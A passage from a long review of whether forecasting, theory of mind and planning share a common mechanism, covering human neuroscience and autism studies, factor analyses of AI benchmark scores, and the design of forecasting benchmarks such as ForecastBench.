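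Dafni-Merom, Monsa and colleagues (2024), in *Travelling beyond time*, scanned the same people on several tasks, although none was a standard test of theory of mind. The 28 participants saw people's names and judged whether each person was politically to their left or right, more or less moral than they were, or already married. They answered first as themselves and then from an imagined position: further to the right, less moral, or five years in the future. The researchers looked for brain areas that were more active when participants answered from the imagined position. On average, 23.5% of the active voxels (the tiny cubes into which a scan divides the brain) responded in all three kinds of judgment, another 27% in two, and about half in only one.

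Even the shared half may not reflect a shared way of imagining other perspectives. Participants were slower and less accurate when answering from an imagined position, and the activity overlapped most with a network involved in cognitive control. Some of the overlap could therefore come from extra effort, which would fit an explanation based on general ability. Each voxel also contains many thousands of neurons, so two tasks can activate the same voxel through different cells.

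Another experiment, reviewed by Pendleton and Clayton, supports Hassabis and Maguire's point that imagination doesn't have to involve the future. Participants recombined details of past experiences to imagine new events, some set in the past and some in the future. One group of brain regions was more active when people imagined events in either period than when they remembered real ones. Some regions that researchers had linked to thinking about the future may therefore support imagination in general.

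The same review describes more direct evidence about planning, from studies of rodents. Certain cells in a rat's brain fire when the rat is in particular places. Just before the rat sets off towards a goal, these cells can fire in sequences that trace possible routes to it. Studies of people have found similar activity during imagined navigation and planning. We would expect this activity if brains plan by running a model of the world forward, but it doesn't show that people use the same process to work out what others believe.

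### Do people who are good at one tend to be good at the other?

To find out whether the abilities vary together, researchers have to give the same people several tests. *Self-projection in middle childhood* (Adornetti, Chiera and colleagues, 2021) tested 96 Italian-speaking children aged 8 to 10. For theory of mind, the children saw pictures of a girl whose face was hidden, such as one of her on a roller coaster, and chose the photograph that showed how she felt. For future thinking, they imagined a trip to a place such as a snowy landscape and chose which of three objects they would need. A coat was correct, a bathing suit was useless, and ice cubes were included to tempt children who simply associated them with snow. The children then explained their choices.

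Children who were better at recognising the girl's feelings also tended to choose better objects, with a correlation of 0.36. The link remained after controls for age, IQ, working memory and attention. IQ barely correlated with the theory-of-mind score, so general ability, at least as that IQ test measured it, does not explain the result.

By contrast, the quality of the children's explanations had a correlation of only 0.10 with theory of mind, even though explanation scores left more room for differences to show. They averaged 3.8 out of 6, compared with 5.5 out of 6 for choosing objects. Adornetti and colleagues suggest that choosing an object depends on anticipating feelings, as the theory-of-mind test did, while explaining the choice is more like reasoning about beliefs. A simpler possibility is that object choice and theory of mind correlated partly because both tests asked children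 to pick a picture, whereas the explanations required them to talk.

Results for other age groups are mixed. In one study that Adornetti and colleagues review, four-year-olds with better theory of mind were more willing to wait for a reward if they could share it, but three-year-olds showed no such link. Hanson, Atance and Paluck (2014) found no correlation between theory of mind and future thinking in children aged three to five. They suspected that this was because the tests were too different. Most of their theory-of-mind tests required children to recognise a belief that conflicted with their own knowledge, while the future-thinking tests involved no such conflict.

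Adornetti and colleagues argue that a link appears when both tests involve conflicting perspectives or neither does. They designed their own study without conflict, and the result for choosing objects fits their argument, but the result for explanations does not. Even if they are right, tests that involve conflict could correlate because children must suppress their own view in both, not because they imagine the other perspective in the same way.

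Buckner and Carroll also point to studies suggesting that these abilities emerge together at about age four. This is weak evidence for a common mechanism, because four-year-olds are getting better at most things. Release dates cause the same problem in comparisons of AI models.

### Studies of autism

Many autistic people find theory-of-mind tests difficult. If those difficulties come from a problem with self-projection, the same people should also find it hard to imagine their future and to navigate. *Episodic Memory and Episodic Future Thinking Impairments in High-Functioning Autism Spectrum Disorder* (Lind, Williams and colleagues, 2013) compared 27 autistic adults with 29 non-autistic adults of similar age and IQ. Participants described events from their past, events that might happen to them, and fictitious scenes such as a beach or a museum. The researchers scored each description from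 0 to 60 for how rich and coherent it was.

The autistic adults averaged 36.3 and the others 39.5, a gap of about two-thirds of a standard deviation. The gap did not differ significantly between the three kinds of description. Difficulty with self-projection alone should not have affected descriptions of the fictitious scenes, so Lind and colleagues concluded that the underlying difficulty was with scene construction.

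But their correlations fit self-projection somewhat better. In the theory of mind test, participants described what two animated triangles were doing. Viewers must refer to mental states to explain the clips of coaxing or mocking, but not to describe those of chasing or fighting. After controlling for scores on the chasing and fighting clips and on fictitious scenes, Lind and colleagues found a correlation of 0.29 between theory of mind and descriptions of past and future events. The correlation between theory of mind and fictitious scenes was 0.14. However, the difference was not statistically significant, and the 0.29 correlation combines remembering with imagining the future, so it cannot show a link with imagining the future alone.

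Navigation should distinguish the hypotheses more clearly. In *Spatial Navigation Impairments Among Intellectually High-Functioning Adults With Autism Spectrum Disorder* (Lind, Williams and colleagues, 2013), participants searched a virtual island for an object whose location they had to remember. Navigation correlated at 0.66 with theory of mind, which fell to 0.40 after controlling for easier versions of both tests. Its correlation with imagining the future was only 0.21 and not statistically significant. This is nearly the opposite of what scene construction predicts. Self-projection correctly predicts the link with theory of mind but also predicts a clear link with imagining the future. The two papers come from the same larger study, so they are not independent evidence.

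*Spatial navigation, episodic memory, episodic future thinking, and theory of mind* (Lind, Bowler and Raber, 2014) tested all four abilities in 20 autistic and 20 non-autistic children. None of the expected correlations between the abilities was statistically significant. Some of the tests were too hard or too easy for the children. The non-autistic children averaged 0.85 out of 4 on the theory-of-mind clips. The questions about the future were so easy that, on average, parents judged 94% of those children's answers likely to be accurate.

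The table lists these studies' correlations between theory of mind and thinking about the future. The confidence intervals are approximate, calculated from the correlations and sample sizes.

| Participants | Measure of future thinking | Correlation with theory of mind | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 children | Choosing the right object | 0.36 | 0.17 to 0.52 |
| The same 96 children | Explaining the choice | 0.10 | −0.10 to 0.29 |
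| 56 adults, 27 of them autistic | Describing past and future events | 0.29 (partial) | 0.02 to 0.52 |
| 20 autistic children | Giving likely answers about their own future | 0.02 | −0.43 to 0.46 |
| 20 non-autistic children | Giving likely answers about their own future | 0.26 | −0.21 to 0.63 |

A true correlation between about 0.2 and 0.3 would fall within every interval. The studies may therefore disagree less than they seem to, with results that vary around the same weak link because the samples were small. The underlying link could also be stronger, since some of the tests were too easy or too hard.

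### Imagining the future is not the same as forecasting it

None of the studies in the table asked participants for a probability. The adults in the autism study received higher scores for richer descriptions, so a vivid account of something that never happened could score well, whereas the Brier score depends only on accuracy. The children's study came closer to forecasting, because the children answered questions about everyday events and their parents judged whether the answers were likely to be right. But most of the events were routine, such as meals and shopping trips, and the parents didn't check what happened.

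Self-projection might even make some forecasts worse. Pendleton and Clayton describe how people project their current preferences and emotions into the future, and so expect it to be more like the present than it turns out to be. Someone who predicts how they will vote next year by imagining themselves in the voting booth may make this mistake. A forecaster who instead looks up how often voters change their minds could avoid it.

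A better test of the link would give the same people a theory-of-mind test and a large set of forecasting questions. Some questions should depend on what particular people decide, such as whether a minister will resign, and others on things like rainfall. If theory of mind helps with forecasting, theory-of-mind scores should be more closely related to accuracy on the questions about people's decisions. If the scores predict accuracy equally well on both kinds, general ability or knowledge is a more likely explanation for the link.

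### What this can contribute to the question about AI

Research on people can suggest hypotheses to test in AI systems. D.B.'s case suggests that self-prediction and forecasting might depend on different parts of a model, so researchers who switch off part of a network should measure both. Given the dispute over scene construction, they could also test whether damaging a model's handling of places and objects harms its theory of mind.

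Researchers could also adapt the designs of these studies to test language models. The triangle clips come in two versions that look alike but differ in whether viewers need to think about mental states. A similar test could pair a story about an outdated belief with one about an outdated map. If a model improved equally on both, it probably became better at following stories. A larger gain on the belief story would be stronger evidence that its theory of mind had improved. The results from the Italian children are another reason to test each capability in more than one format.

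Even strong evidence of a shared mechanism in people would not show that AI systems have one. People can imagine next weekend by drawing on memories of their own lives. A language model learns mainly from text that people wrote, and may be able to answer a question about next weekend from patterns in that text, without imagining itself there. A model might also use one mechanism for abilities that the brain handles separately, because developers train a single network for all of them.

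The size of the correlations does not carry over to AI models either. The Italian children all had IQs between 80 and 130, and the studies of autistic adults excluded anyone with an IQ below 85. AI models differ far more in ability, as the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-5 on the planning tests by Corrêa and colleagues shows. Two abilities that are only weakly related among schoolchildren could rise together across such different models, even if the mechanisms behind them were as separate as they are in children.

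## Factor analyses of benchmark scores

Correlations between abilities are easier to measure in AI models than in people, because public leaderboards list scores for hundreds of models on the same tests. Several researchers have applied factor analysis to these scores, a method psychologists developed to find out whether a few underlying abilities could explain why people who do well on one test tend to do well on others. The method could in principle show whether forecasting, theory of mind and planning in AI models share something beyond general ability.

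### From a table of scores to factors

The analysis starts from a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used a table with 96 rows and 12 columns from the leaderboard of Artificial Analysis, which runs the same tests on models from many developers. Each row is a configuration, meaning one model at one reasoning setting. The steps are:

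1. *Put the benchmarks on one scale.* Subtract each benchmark's average from its scores and divide by their standard deviation.
2. *Correlate every pair of benchmarks.* Twelve benchmarks give 66 correlations. In Zhu's data all of them are positive, and the average rank correlation is 0.79.
3. *Find the weighted sum of scores that varies most between models*, using weights whose squares add up to 1. This sum is the first principal component, and its variance is its eigenvalue.
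4. *Repeat the search for further components*, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones.

The eigenvalues always add up to the number of benchmarks, here 12. Zhu's first component has an eigenvalue of 9.53, so it accounts for 9.53 / 12, or 79.4%, of the total variance.

A principal component mixes what the benchmarks share with errors and quirks that affect only one of them. Factor analysis in the strict sense separates the two. With a single factor, it describes each standardised score as

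score = loading × factor + remainder

The factor is an unobserved quantity that differs from model to model, the loading measures how strongly a benchmark depends on it, and the remainder is the part of the score specific to that benchmark. The predicted correlation between two benchmarks is the product of their loadings. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) gives a loading of 0.94 for a set of graduate-level science questions and 0.82 for a test of using tools while talking to a user, so the predicted correlation between them is 0.77. Squaring a loading gives the share of a benchmark's variance that the factor explains, here 89% and 67%. The average across the study's ten benchmarks is 75%.

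Some studies instead report a factor's share of the variance that the benchmarks have in common. When Zhu extracted three factors, the first accounted for 74.5% of this common variance. That figure has a different denominator from the 79.4% above, so the two are not directly comparable.

### How many factors to keep

There are as many components as benchmarks, and even in random data some are larger than others. Parallel analysis, the usual way to decide how many to keep, compares the real eigenvalues with those from random tables of the same size. Only 5% of random tables with 96 rows and 12 columns have a first eigenvalue above 1.79, and only 5% have a second above 1.57. Zhu's first eigenvalue is 9.53, well above 1.79, but the second is 0.91, below 1.57, so parallel analysis keeps one factor.

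The analysis does not show that the twelve benchmarks measure only one ability. The first component accounts for 9.53 of the 12 units of variance, which leaves 2.47 for the other eleven components. The second would need almost two-thirds of that remainder to reach 1.57.

Parallel analysis can miss an ability that only two benchmarks measure. Suppose, as an invented example, that two of twelve benchmarks test theory of mind and correlate at 0.95, while every other pair correlates at 0.79. With general capability held constant, the two theory-of-mind tests would still correlate at 0.76, so they must share something else. But the second eigenvalue would be only 0.34, and parallel analysis would discard it. If the table contained just one theory-of-mind test, no separate theory-of-mind factor could appear, because a factor consists of variance that several tests share.

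Other rules keep more factors. One that rewards closer fit kept four in Zhu's data. In earlier studies that Zhu describes, Burnell and colleagues found three factors among 29 models and 27 tasks, and Maimon and colleagues found eight among 60 models and 44 benchmarks. The number of factors a study finds therefore depends on the researchers' choice of rule as well as on the models.

### One dominant factor in every study

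Three other studies cover different models and tests. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) analyses models listed on Hugging Face, a site where developers share them. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) uses published scores for major models released between 2019 and 2025. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) uses 19 sets of difficult puzzles from a leaderboard of open models.

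| Study | Models | Tests | Variance explained by the first factor or component | Factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 65.6% of total | Parallel analysis keeps one; the final model adds one for knowledge and reading |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% of total | One |
| Krakauer | 19 with complete scores | 5 | 90% of total | One |
| Zhu | 96 configurations | 12 | 79.4% of total | One |
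| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 72% of common variance, in Zhu's account | One dominant factor |

In people, a general factor usually explains 40 to 50% of the variance in test scores, and the average correlation between tests is between 0.45 and 0.50. Ilić and Gignac found an average correlation of 0.73 between tests of AI systems. Epoch AI's median of 0.73 is a rank correlation from a different set of benchmarks, so the match is a coincidence, but both figures show that benchmark scores are strongly correlated.

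The tests probably explain part of the difference from people. Half of the tests that Ilić and Gignac used had about 300 questions or more, which makes scores very reliable, and no person could answer that many on every test without tiring. Among the six shortest tests, the average correlation was 0.63. The tests were also less varied than those in a good human intelligence test, and none measured spatial ability. Nine of the twelve came from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams. Its three composite tests of specialist knowledge correlated with one another at 0.98 or 0.99, although one covered law and ethics and another covered health.

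Ilić and Gignac's results are also a real example of the problem with parallel analysis. The method kept one factor, but a one-factor model fitted the data poorly, scoring 0.814 on an index where 0.95 is the usual minimum. To get a good fit, they had to add a second factor for knowledge and reading, and allow separately for the overlap within three pairs of similar tests, such as European and US history. Some groups of tests therefore had more in common than the general factor could explain.

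### Does the general factor weaken over time?

Krakauer argues that the general factor has peaked. In an analysis of four benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variance among models released between March 2023 and March 2024. This fell to 80% for models released in the next six months and 64% for those released since September 2024. Krakauer attributes this to developers first taking the same approach, training larger models on more data, and later specialising in areas such as step-by-step reasoning and tool use.

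The last figure comes from only four models, too few for parallel analysis. The earlier decline, from 92% to 77% when Krakauer added a fifth benchmark, has slightly better support, with seven models in each period. But scores had risen towards the maximum on several of these tests, which lowers correlations even if the models have not become more specialised. In two studies that used many more models and included harder tests, the first dimension still explained 75% (Haznitrama and colleagues) and 79% (Zhu) of the variance. Both studies pool models of different ages, which may have raised these figures, so they do not settle the question.

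Release dates account for some of the general factor. When Krakauer removed a straight-line time trend from each of the five benchmarks, the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%, and the average correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.71. Zhu found that release date explained about half of the variation in the first factor. Removing the trend lowered that factor's share of the common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the 95% interval for this change runs from a 5-point rise to a 33-point fall, so its size is very uncertain. In both studies, parallel analysis still kept one factor after the adjustment, so the general factor is unlikely to be only a by-product of later models being better at everything.

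Krakauer also subtracted the first component from the five benchmarks and correlated what was left. Seven of the ten correlations were negative, and the average was −0.24. Krakauer takes this as evidence that models gain some abilities at the expense of others. But the subtraction itself produces negative correlations, just as controlling for an index that includes the tests does. All five benchmarks have nearly equal weight in the component, so removing it is almost the same as subtracting each model's average score. With five benchmarks, this alone gives an average correlation of about −0.25.

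The same calculation with only forecasting, theory of mind and planning scores would give an average of about −0.5 for any set of models. The pattern of the remaining correlations is more informative than their average. In Krakauer's data, competition mathematics and graduate-level science still correlated at 0.59 after the subtraction, as did school arithmetic and programming at 0.53.

### Is the factor just model size?

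Researchers decide what to call a factor by looking at which tests load on it. Kearns argues that when they call the dominant factor a general capability, they may really be measuring model size, the number of parameters (adjustable values) that a model learns in training. Larger models score higher on most tests, so a factor analysis of test scores alone will find a factor that largely follows size. In Ilić and Gignac's data, the general factor had a correlation of 0.54 with the number of parameters, so a linear relationship with size accounts for about 29% of the variance in general ability between those models.

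This is a problem of construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. A test of mathematical ability should correlate with other mathematics tests, and more strongly than it does with tests of history or geography. If it correlates equally with all of them, there is no evidence that it measures mathematical ability in particular. By the same standard, a theory-of-mind benchmark that correlates with planning scores should correlate more strongly with other theory-of-mind tests.

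Kearns's solution is to put size into the analysis. Scores rise with size along an S-shaped curve, which begins at the level of guessing and flattens near the maximum:

score = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−α(log n − β)))

Here n is the number of parameters, c is the chance of guessing correctly, β is the value of log n at which the curve is halfway up, and α determines how steep it is. On a test with four options, c is 0.25, so a model at the halfway point should score 62.5%. Kearns uses this curve to transform the scores, then models size as influencing a set of underlying capabilities, which influence the scores. Each step allows for error, so two models of the same size can differ in capability. According to Kearns, this version fits the data better than ordinary factor analysis after accounting for complexity, and no longer contains the dominant factor.

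Model size explains only part of the correlation between puzzles. In Zhu's account of the results, subtracting the scores that size predicts lowered the average correlation from 0.64 to 0.48. The correlation that remains among models of the same size could come from better training data or post-training, or from an ability that some models have more of than their size would suggest.

A correlation that disappears when network size is held constant may still be real. If larger networks learn better world models, holding size constant also removes the effect of those world models, just as holding general capability constant can. Developers mostly do not publish parameter counts for the most capable models, so Zhu adjusted for release date instead.

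Even after a perfect adjustment, a general factor need not reflect a single ability. Krakauer recalls Godfrey Thomson's 1916 demonstration that tests can also correlate because they draw on overlapping processes. Suppose models have 100 small, unrelated skills, and each test draws equally on a random 80 of them. Two tests will then share 64 skills on average, which gives a correlation of 64 / 80, or 0.80. A factor analysis of many such tests would find one strong general factor, although no single ability produces it. Benchmark scores alone are therefore not enough to distinguish a shared world model from many overlapping test demands.

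### Why a structural and a predictive test can disagree

Four of the twelve benchmarks imitate paid work, such as completing banking tasks or using a computer's command line. Zhu tested in two ways whether these four measure anything that other benchmarks miss, and the results conflict.

In the structural test, Zhu checked whether the four work benchmarks formed a factor of their own after adjustment for release date. Parallel analysis kept only one factor, so they did not. When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, all four loaded mainly on the same one. But a general-knowledge test that penalises false answers also loaded on that factor at 0.69, higher than two of the four work benchmarks, so it is hard to regard the factor as a specific ability to do paid work.

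In the predictive test, Zhu hid one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. Zhu fitted the predictions on four-fifths of the models and checked them on the rest, repeating this until every model had been used for checking. A simple average of the other benchmarks explained 77% of the variance in the hidden work benchmarks, and three factors explained 81%. The improvement is small, but its interval excludes zero.

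The advantage of three factors reversed when Zhu used decision trees to make the predictions, although the trees fitted the data worse. Three factors also improved predictions of the eight benchmarks unrelated to paid work, on average by slightly more than for the paid-work benchmarks. The extra information therefore seems to concern the whole set of tests, and is not evidence of a distinct ability to do paid work.

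Parallel analysis and the predictive test give different results because parallel analysis detects a second dimension only if it is large enough to stand out from random data, while a predictive test can detect a much smaller one. In the invented example with two theory-of-mind tests, parallel analysis discards the link between them. But the average of the other eleven benchmarks explains 80% of the variance in the first test, and adding the second theory-of-mind test as a separate predictor raises this to 91%.

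### What the batteries leave out

None of these factor analyses can show directly whether forecasting, theory of mind and planning share a factor, because their tests do not cover those abilities. The table lists what comes closest.

| Study | Forecasting | Theory of mind | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | None; one test asks how an everyday scene continues | None | None |
| Haznitrama and colleagues, ten-benchmark analysis | None | None; one test involves talking to a user | No direct test; some tasks need several steps |
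| Krakauer, five-benchmark analysis | None | None | None |
| Zhu | None | None; some tasks involve talking to a user | No direct test; several benchmarks need a series of actions |
| Kearns | None | No direct test; one set of puzzles asks about sarcasm | No direct test; one set involves tracking shuffled objects |

The test of how a scene continues is a little like forecasting, but its answers already exist and models choose from four options instead of giving probabilities. The banking and command-line tasks probably require planning, but they also require software knowledge and the ability to follow instructions, so a high score on them is weaker evidence of planning than a valid solution to a block-stacking problem.

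The missing tests might not fit the general factor. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models three tests adapted from neuropsychology, including one in which a model searches boxes for hidden tokens and must avoid boxes already shown to be empty. The combined score correlated at 0.86 with the average of eleven standard benchmarks, but one version of the tests, a set of visual pattern puzzles, correlated with that average at only 0.09. With at most ten models, the 95% interval for that figure is at least as wide as −0.57 to 0.68, so the puzzles may be more closely related to general capability than they appear. The result still shows that a strong general factor in one set of tests does not guarantee a high correlation with a new kind of test.

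Another way to fill the gap is to rate the individual questions in existing benchmarks. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) rates each question on 18 scales according to what it demands. One scale is for modelling other minds, and others cover logical reasoning and different kinds of knowledge. A false-belief story might get a high rating for mind modelling and a low one for mathematics. A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and its abilities on all the scales make up its profile.

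In the profiles of 15 language models, knowledge depended heavily on model size. Models trained to reason at length did better than standard ones on both logical reasoning and mind modelling, which is some evidence that theory of mind improves along with other kinds of reasoning. But many questions require several abilities at once, so a model that improved only at logic could also appear to have improved at mind modelling.

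### How to look for a narrower factor

A better study would test whether the three capabilities still correlate after controlling for general ability. Ilić and Gignac show how to do this. In their final model, every test loads on the general factor, and the knowledge and reading tests also load on a second factor independent of it. Their loadings on this second factor averaged 0.50, so these tests had more in common than general ability.

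To do the same for forecasting, theory of mind and planning, researchers would need several tests of each, in different formats, and separate tests of reasoning and knowledge. They should estimate general ability only from the separate tests, to avoid negative correlations like Krakauer's. If a common factor remained, they could then remove reasoning ability specifically, since all three may depend on thinking through a problem in steps. If a factor still remained, it would be much harder to attribute to general ability.

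Researchers could also adapt Zhu's predictive test to check whether adding theory of mind and planning scores to general ability improves predictions of forecasting scores. Either approach needs many models. To have an 80% chance of detecting a remaining correlation of 0.3, the study would need about 86 models, and more if some were near-copies of one another.

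## How each capability tracks general capability

Unlike the factor analyses, other studies test forecasting, theory of mind or planning directly, but each study tests only one of the three. Researchers can compare these scores with measures of general capability. If two scores both correlate with general capability, that alone gives them a correlation with each other equal to the product of their correlations with general capability.

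Of the three, forecasting has by far the most evidence. Its correlation with general capability can be positive or negative, depending on the question and the scoring rule.

### Forecasting leaderboards rank systems, not models

AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people on some tests. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The institute found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between the leading AI systems and superforecasters, who are people with exceptional records of accurate forecasting. The p-value was 0.41 for the top system, made by Cassi AI, and between 0.14 and 0.16 for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. The comparison is indirect because the superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024 and answered different questions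 from the latest AI systems.

Later results from Metaculus, a forecasting platform, are similar. AI systems came first, second and fifth in its seasonal cup in September 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. In a separate Metaculus contest, ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, which is well within the noise (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025.

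These rankings are limited evidence of how forecasting tracks general capability, because the top entries are systems rather than single models. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for news and discards what is old or irrelevant. Several models then make forecasts, and another model reviews their reasoning and gives the final probability. The ECI scores individual models, so a system like this has no ECI score. Cassi could also improve its forecasts by improving its news search, without changing the models. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* estimates that ordinary models are about six months behind the specialised systems.

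Single models have also improved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reports a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.117 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from October 2024, and 0.102 for a preview of Grok 4.20 from a year later. This is consistent with forecasting following general capability, but almost any skill that improved that year would show the same pattern.

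### How market prices inflate the scores

Half of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as a probability. The benchmark's prompts can include the market's price from ten days before the forecasts are due, so a model can score well just by repeating it. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis, calculated how much this helps. ForecastBench reports a Brier Index from 0 to 100, on which Epoch AI puts an uninformed guess at 50. The Forecasting Research Institute ran its own baseline models on the same questions with and without the price:

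| Forecaster | Brier Index on market questions |
|---|---|
| Baseline models without the price (median) | 51.5 |
| Baseline models with the price (median) | 68.1 |
| Repeating the price unchanged | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's best entry | 76.6 |

Most other entries also did badly by this standard. On the public leaderboard, 204 of 273 scored no higher than they would have by repeating the price in the prompt. Dominus also found that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than the market, and describes this as losing to the price they had seen. But ForecastBench's adjusted scores use the price on the day forecasts were due. That price was more accurate and wasn't in the prompts, so it was harder to beat than the one the entries had seen.

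The price also makes the scores less useful for studying how forecasting varies with other capabilities. Suppose a model's own estimate is 30 percentage points away from the price, and the model moves nine-tenths of the way towards it. Its final forecast is only 3 points away, so a much better forecaster who relied on the price as heavily would submit almost the same number. The scores would therefore largely hide differences in forecasting ability. Removing the price also causes a problem, because the typical baseline model then does little better than guessing. Dominus notes that forecasts close to the price don't prove copying, since a system might find the current price online or reach the same number independently.

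The index also changes when forecasts do not. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) gave superforecasters 80.3 on market questions in April, against 75.8 for the best AI system. By August the superforecasters' index was 75.6, although they had made no new forecasts. The formula, in Dominus's account, is

index = 100 × (1 − sqrt(C + a))

where a is the forecaster's average Brier score minus the market's on the same questions, and C is the market's average over all questions so far. The superforecasters' a stayed at −0.0173, but C rose as harder questions entered the pool. Anyone correlating the index with another score should therefore use values from a single day. Good Judgment sells superforecasting services, so it has an interest in this comparison.

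Another benchmark, Prophet Arena, separates a model's judgement from its ability to search by giving every model the same news and market prices (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025, *LLM-as-a-Prophet*). It then compares the models' forecasts with the market's own. Seeing the prices can still make the models' forecasts more alike, but differences between them don't come from better searching.

### Predicting which ventures will raise money

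The tournament in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, a draft paper by Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), avoids both problems because it tests single models and there is no market price to copy. It used 30 technology projects on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter that were still collecting money. Each model compared every pair of projects in both orders, making 870 comparisons, and picked the project it expected to raise more. The researchers turned each model's choices into a ranking and correlated it with the amounts the projects eventually raised.

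The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a rank correlation of 0.74 and put about 79% of pairs in the right order. Human correlations ranged from 0.04 to 0.45, measured for 346 managers as a group and for three investors individually. Csaszar and colleagues also checked how well three standard benchmarks predicted accuracy across 19 models. The correlations and approximate intervals below are calculated from the variance explained and the number of models.

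| Benchmark | Subject | Variance explained | Correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions that need several steps of reasoning | 32% | 0.57 | 0.15 to 0.81 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming | 9% | 0.30 | −0.17 to 0.67 |
| MMLU-Pro | Broad academic knowledge | 4% | 0.20 | −0.28 to 0.60 |

Csaszar and colleagues conclude that foresight depends more on combining ideas from different fields than on knowing facts. That may be right, but the intervals overlap so much that another set of models could change the order of the correlations. Humanity's Last Exam is also very hard, so it may separate strong models that all do well on MMLU-Pro. That would give it a higher correlation whatever the reason for the models' differences.

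The true correlation with Humanity's Last Exam could be higher than 0.57, because noise in the tournament scores may have lowered the measured figure. When the researchers repeated the tournament with 26 other projects, the two rankings of the models' accuracy correlated at about 0.54. If we treat that as the tournament's reliability, the correlation corrected for this noise is 0.57 / sqrt(0.54), or roughly 0.77.

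One comparison gives limited evidence that reasoning helps. Csaszar and colleagues scored each model on the money its top five picks raised, as a share of the total for the five projects that raised the most. Grok 4 Fast scored 89% with reasoning and 42% without. But the largest project raised \$481,926, about 41% of the top-five total, so missing it could account for most of the gap.

### Knowledge and subject matter

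General capability may help with forecasting partly because more capable models remember relevant events better. In *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts*, Bhaskara, Gupta and Yeon (2026) asked four recent models about past prediction-market questions and about questions still open. For each open question, they found the ten most similar past ones and checked how well the model remembered the outcomes. Forecasts tended to be closer to the market price when the model remembered more of these outcomes correctly. The expected squared distance from the market price was about 0.03 lower with perfect recall than with no correct recall. Agreement with the market isn't the same as accuracy, and a model may have seen more text about some subjects, which would improve both its memory and its forecasts.

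Such effects could make a model good at forecasting some subjects and poor at others. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (Karkar and Chopra, 2026) tested four models on yes-or-no questions. On average, they answered 85% correctly in geopolitics and 47% in finance. Each model's average across all six subjects was between 63% and 66%. Giving the models recent news articles did not reliably help. The articles raised GPT-4.1's accuracy on finance from 40% to 68% but lowered it on entertainment from 64% to 44%. Each subject had only 25 questions, so many of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

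The Brier scores in the same study look unreliable. GPT-4.1 answered 88% of geopolitics questions correctly, yet its Brier score was 0.40. If a model gives its chosen answer a probability of at least 0.5, a correct answer scores at most 0.25 and a wrong one at most 1, so GPT-4.1's average should be at most 0.34. The prompt asked for a "confidence", and some models may have given their confidence in a "no" where the scoring required the probability of a "yes". This mistake could make a capable model look like a poor forecaster.

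### More capable models can make worse forecasts

*Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) compares forecasting with the ECI most directly, and it found both positive and negative correlations. The researchers had computer players compete in FreeCiv, a strategy game about building empires, then stopped each game partway through and described its state in a written report. Language models used the reports to forecast quantities such as a civilisation's money, population and number of cities over seven time horizons. The games were new, so no model could have learned the answers in training.

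For each subject, the researchers asked two kinds of question. The first was yes-or-no, such as whether the Romans would have more money at turn 180 than at turn 60, and they scored the answers with the Brier score. For the second, models estimated the amount itself by giving its 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles. A 90th percentile of 800, for instance, means the model assigns a 90% chance to the amount being 800 or less.

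The researchers scored these answers with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). It amounts to asking "Will the amount be above z?" for every possible value of z, taking the squared error each time and adding up the results:

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1[z ≥ y])² dz

Here F(z) is the forecast probability that the amount will be z or less, and y is the actual amount. The term 1[z ≥ y] equals 1 when z is at least y and 0 otherwise. A lower CRPS is better, but Merrill and colleagues reversed the sign of their correlations, so a positive number means more capable models forecast better. The correlations below cover 27 to 30 models, with ECIs from 114 to 155.

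| Task | Score | Rank correlation with ECI |
|---|---|---|
| FreeCiv amounts, shortest horizon | CRPS | +0.67 |
| FreeCiv amounts, longest horizon | CRPS | −0.42 |
| FreeCiv yes-or-no questions | Brier | +0.45 |
| Simulated epidemics | CRPS | −0.62 |
| Straight-line growth followed by a fall | CRPS | +0.61 |

The simulated epidemics help explain the negative correlations. Each epidemic grew exponentially until an intervention reduced transmission, and cases eventually peaked and fell. The models saw 60 days of rising numbers without being told what they represented, and had to forecast up to 210 days ahead. In the straight-line control, numbers rose by steady amounts before a similar fall. Merrill and colleagues report the control's correlation as +0.61 in their main text but describe it as null at all horizons in an appendix. Either way, a fall alone did not make the more capable models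 forecast worse.

A forecaster who recognises exponential growth but extrapolates it for too long can make a much larger error than one who misses the pattern. Suppose cases in an epidemic are rising by 10% a day, but the epidemic ends before 210 days have passed. A forecaster who extrapolates the exponential growth over the full 210 days expects cases to multiply by about 490 million, while one who adds the same number of cases every day expects them to multiply by 22.

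### How the scoring rule changes the sign

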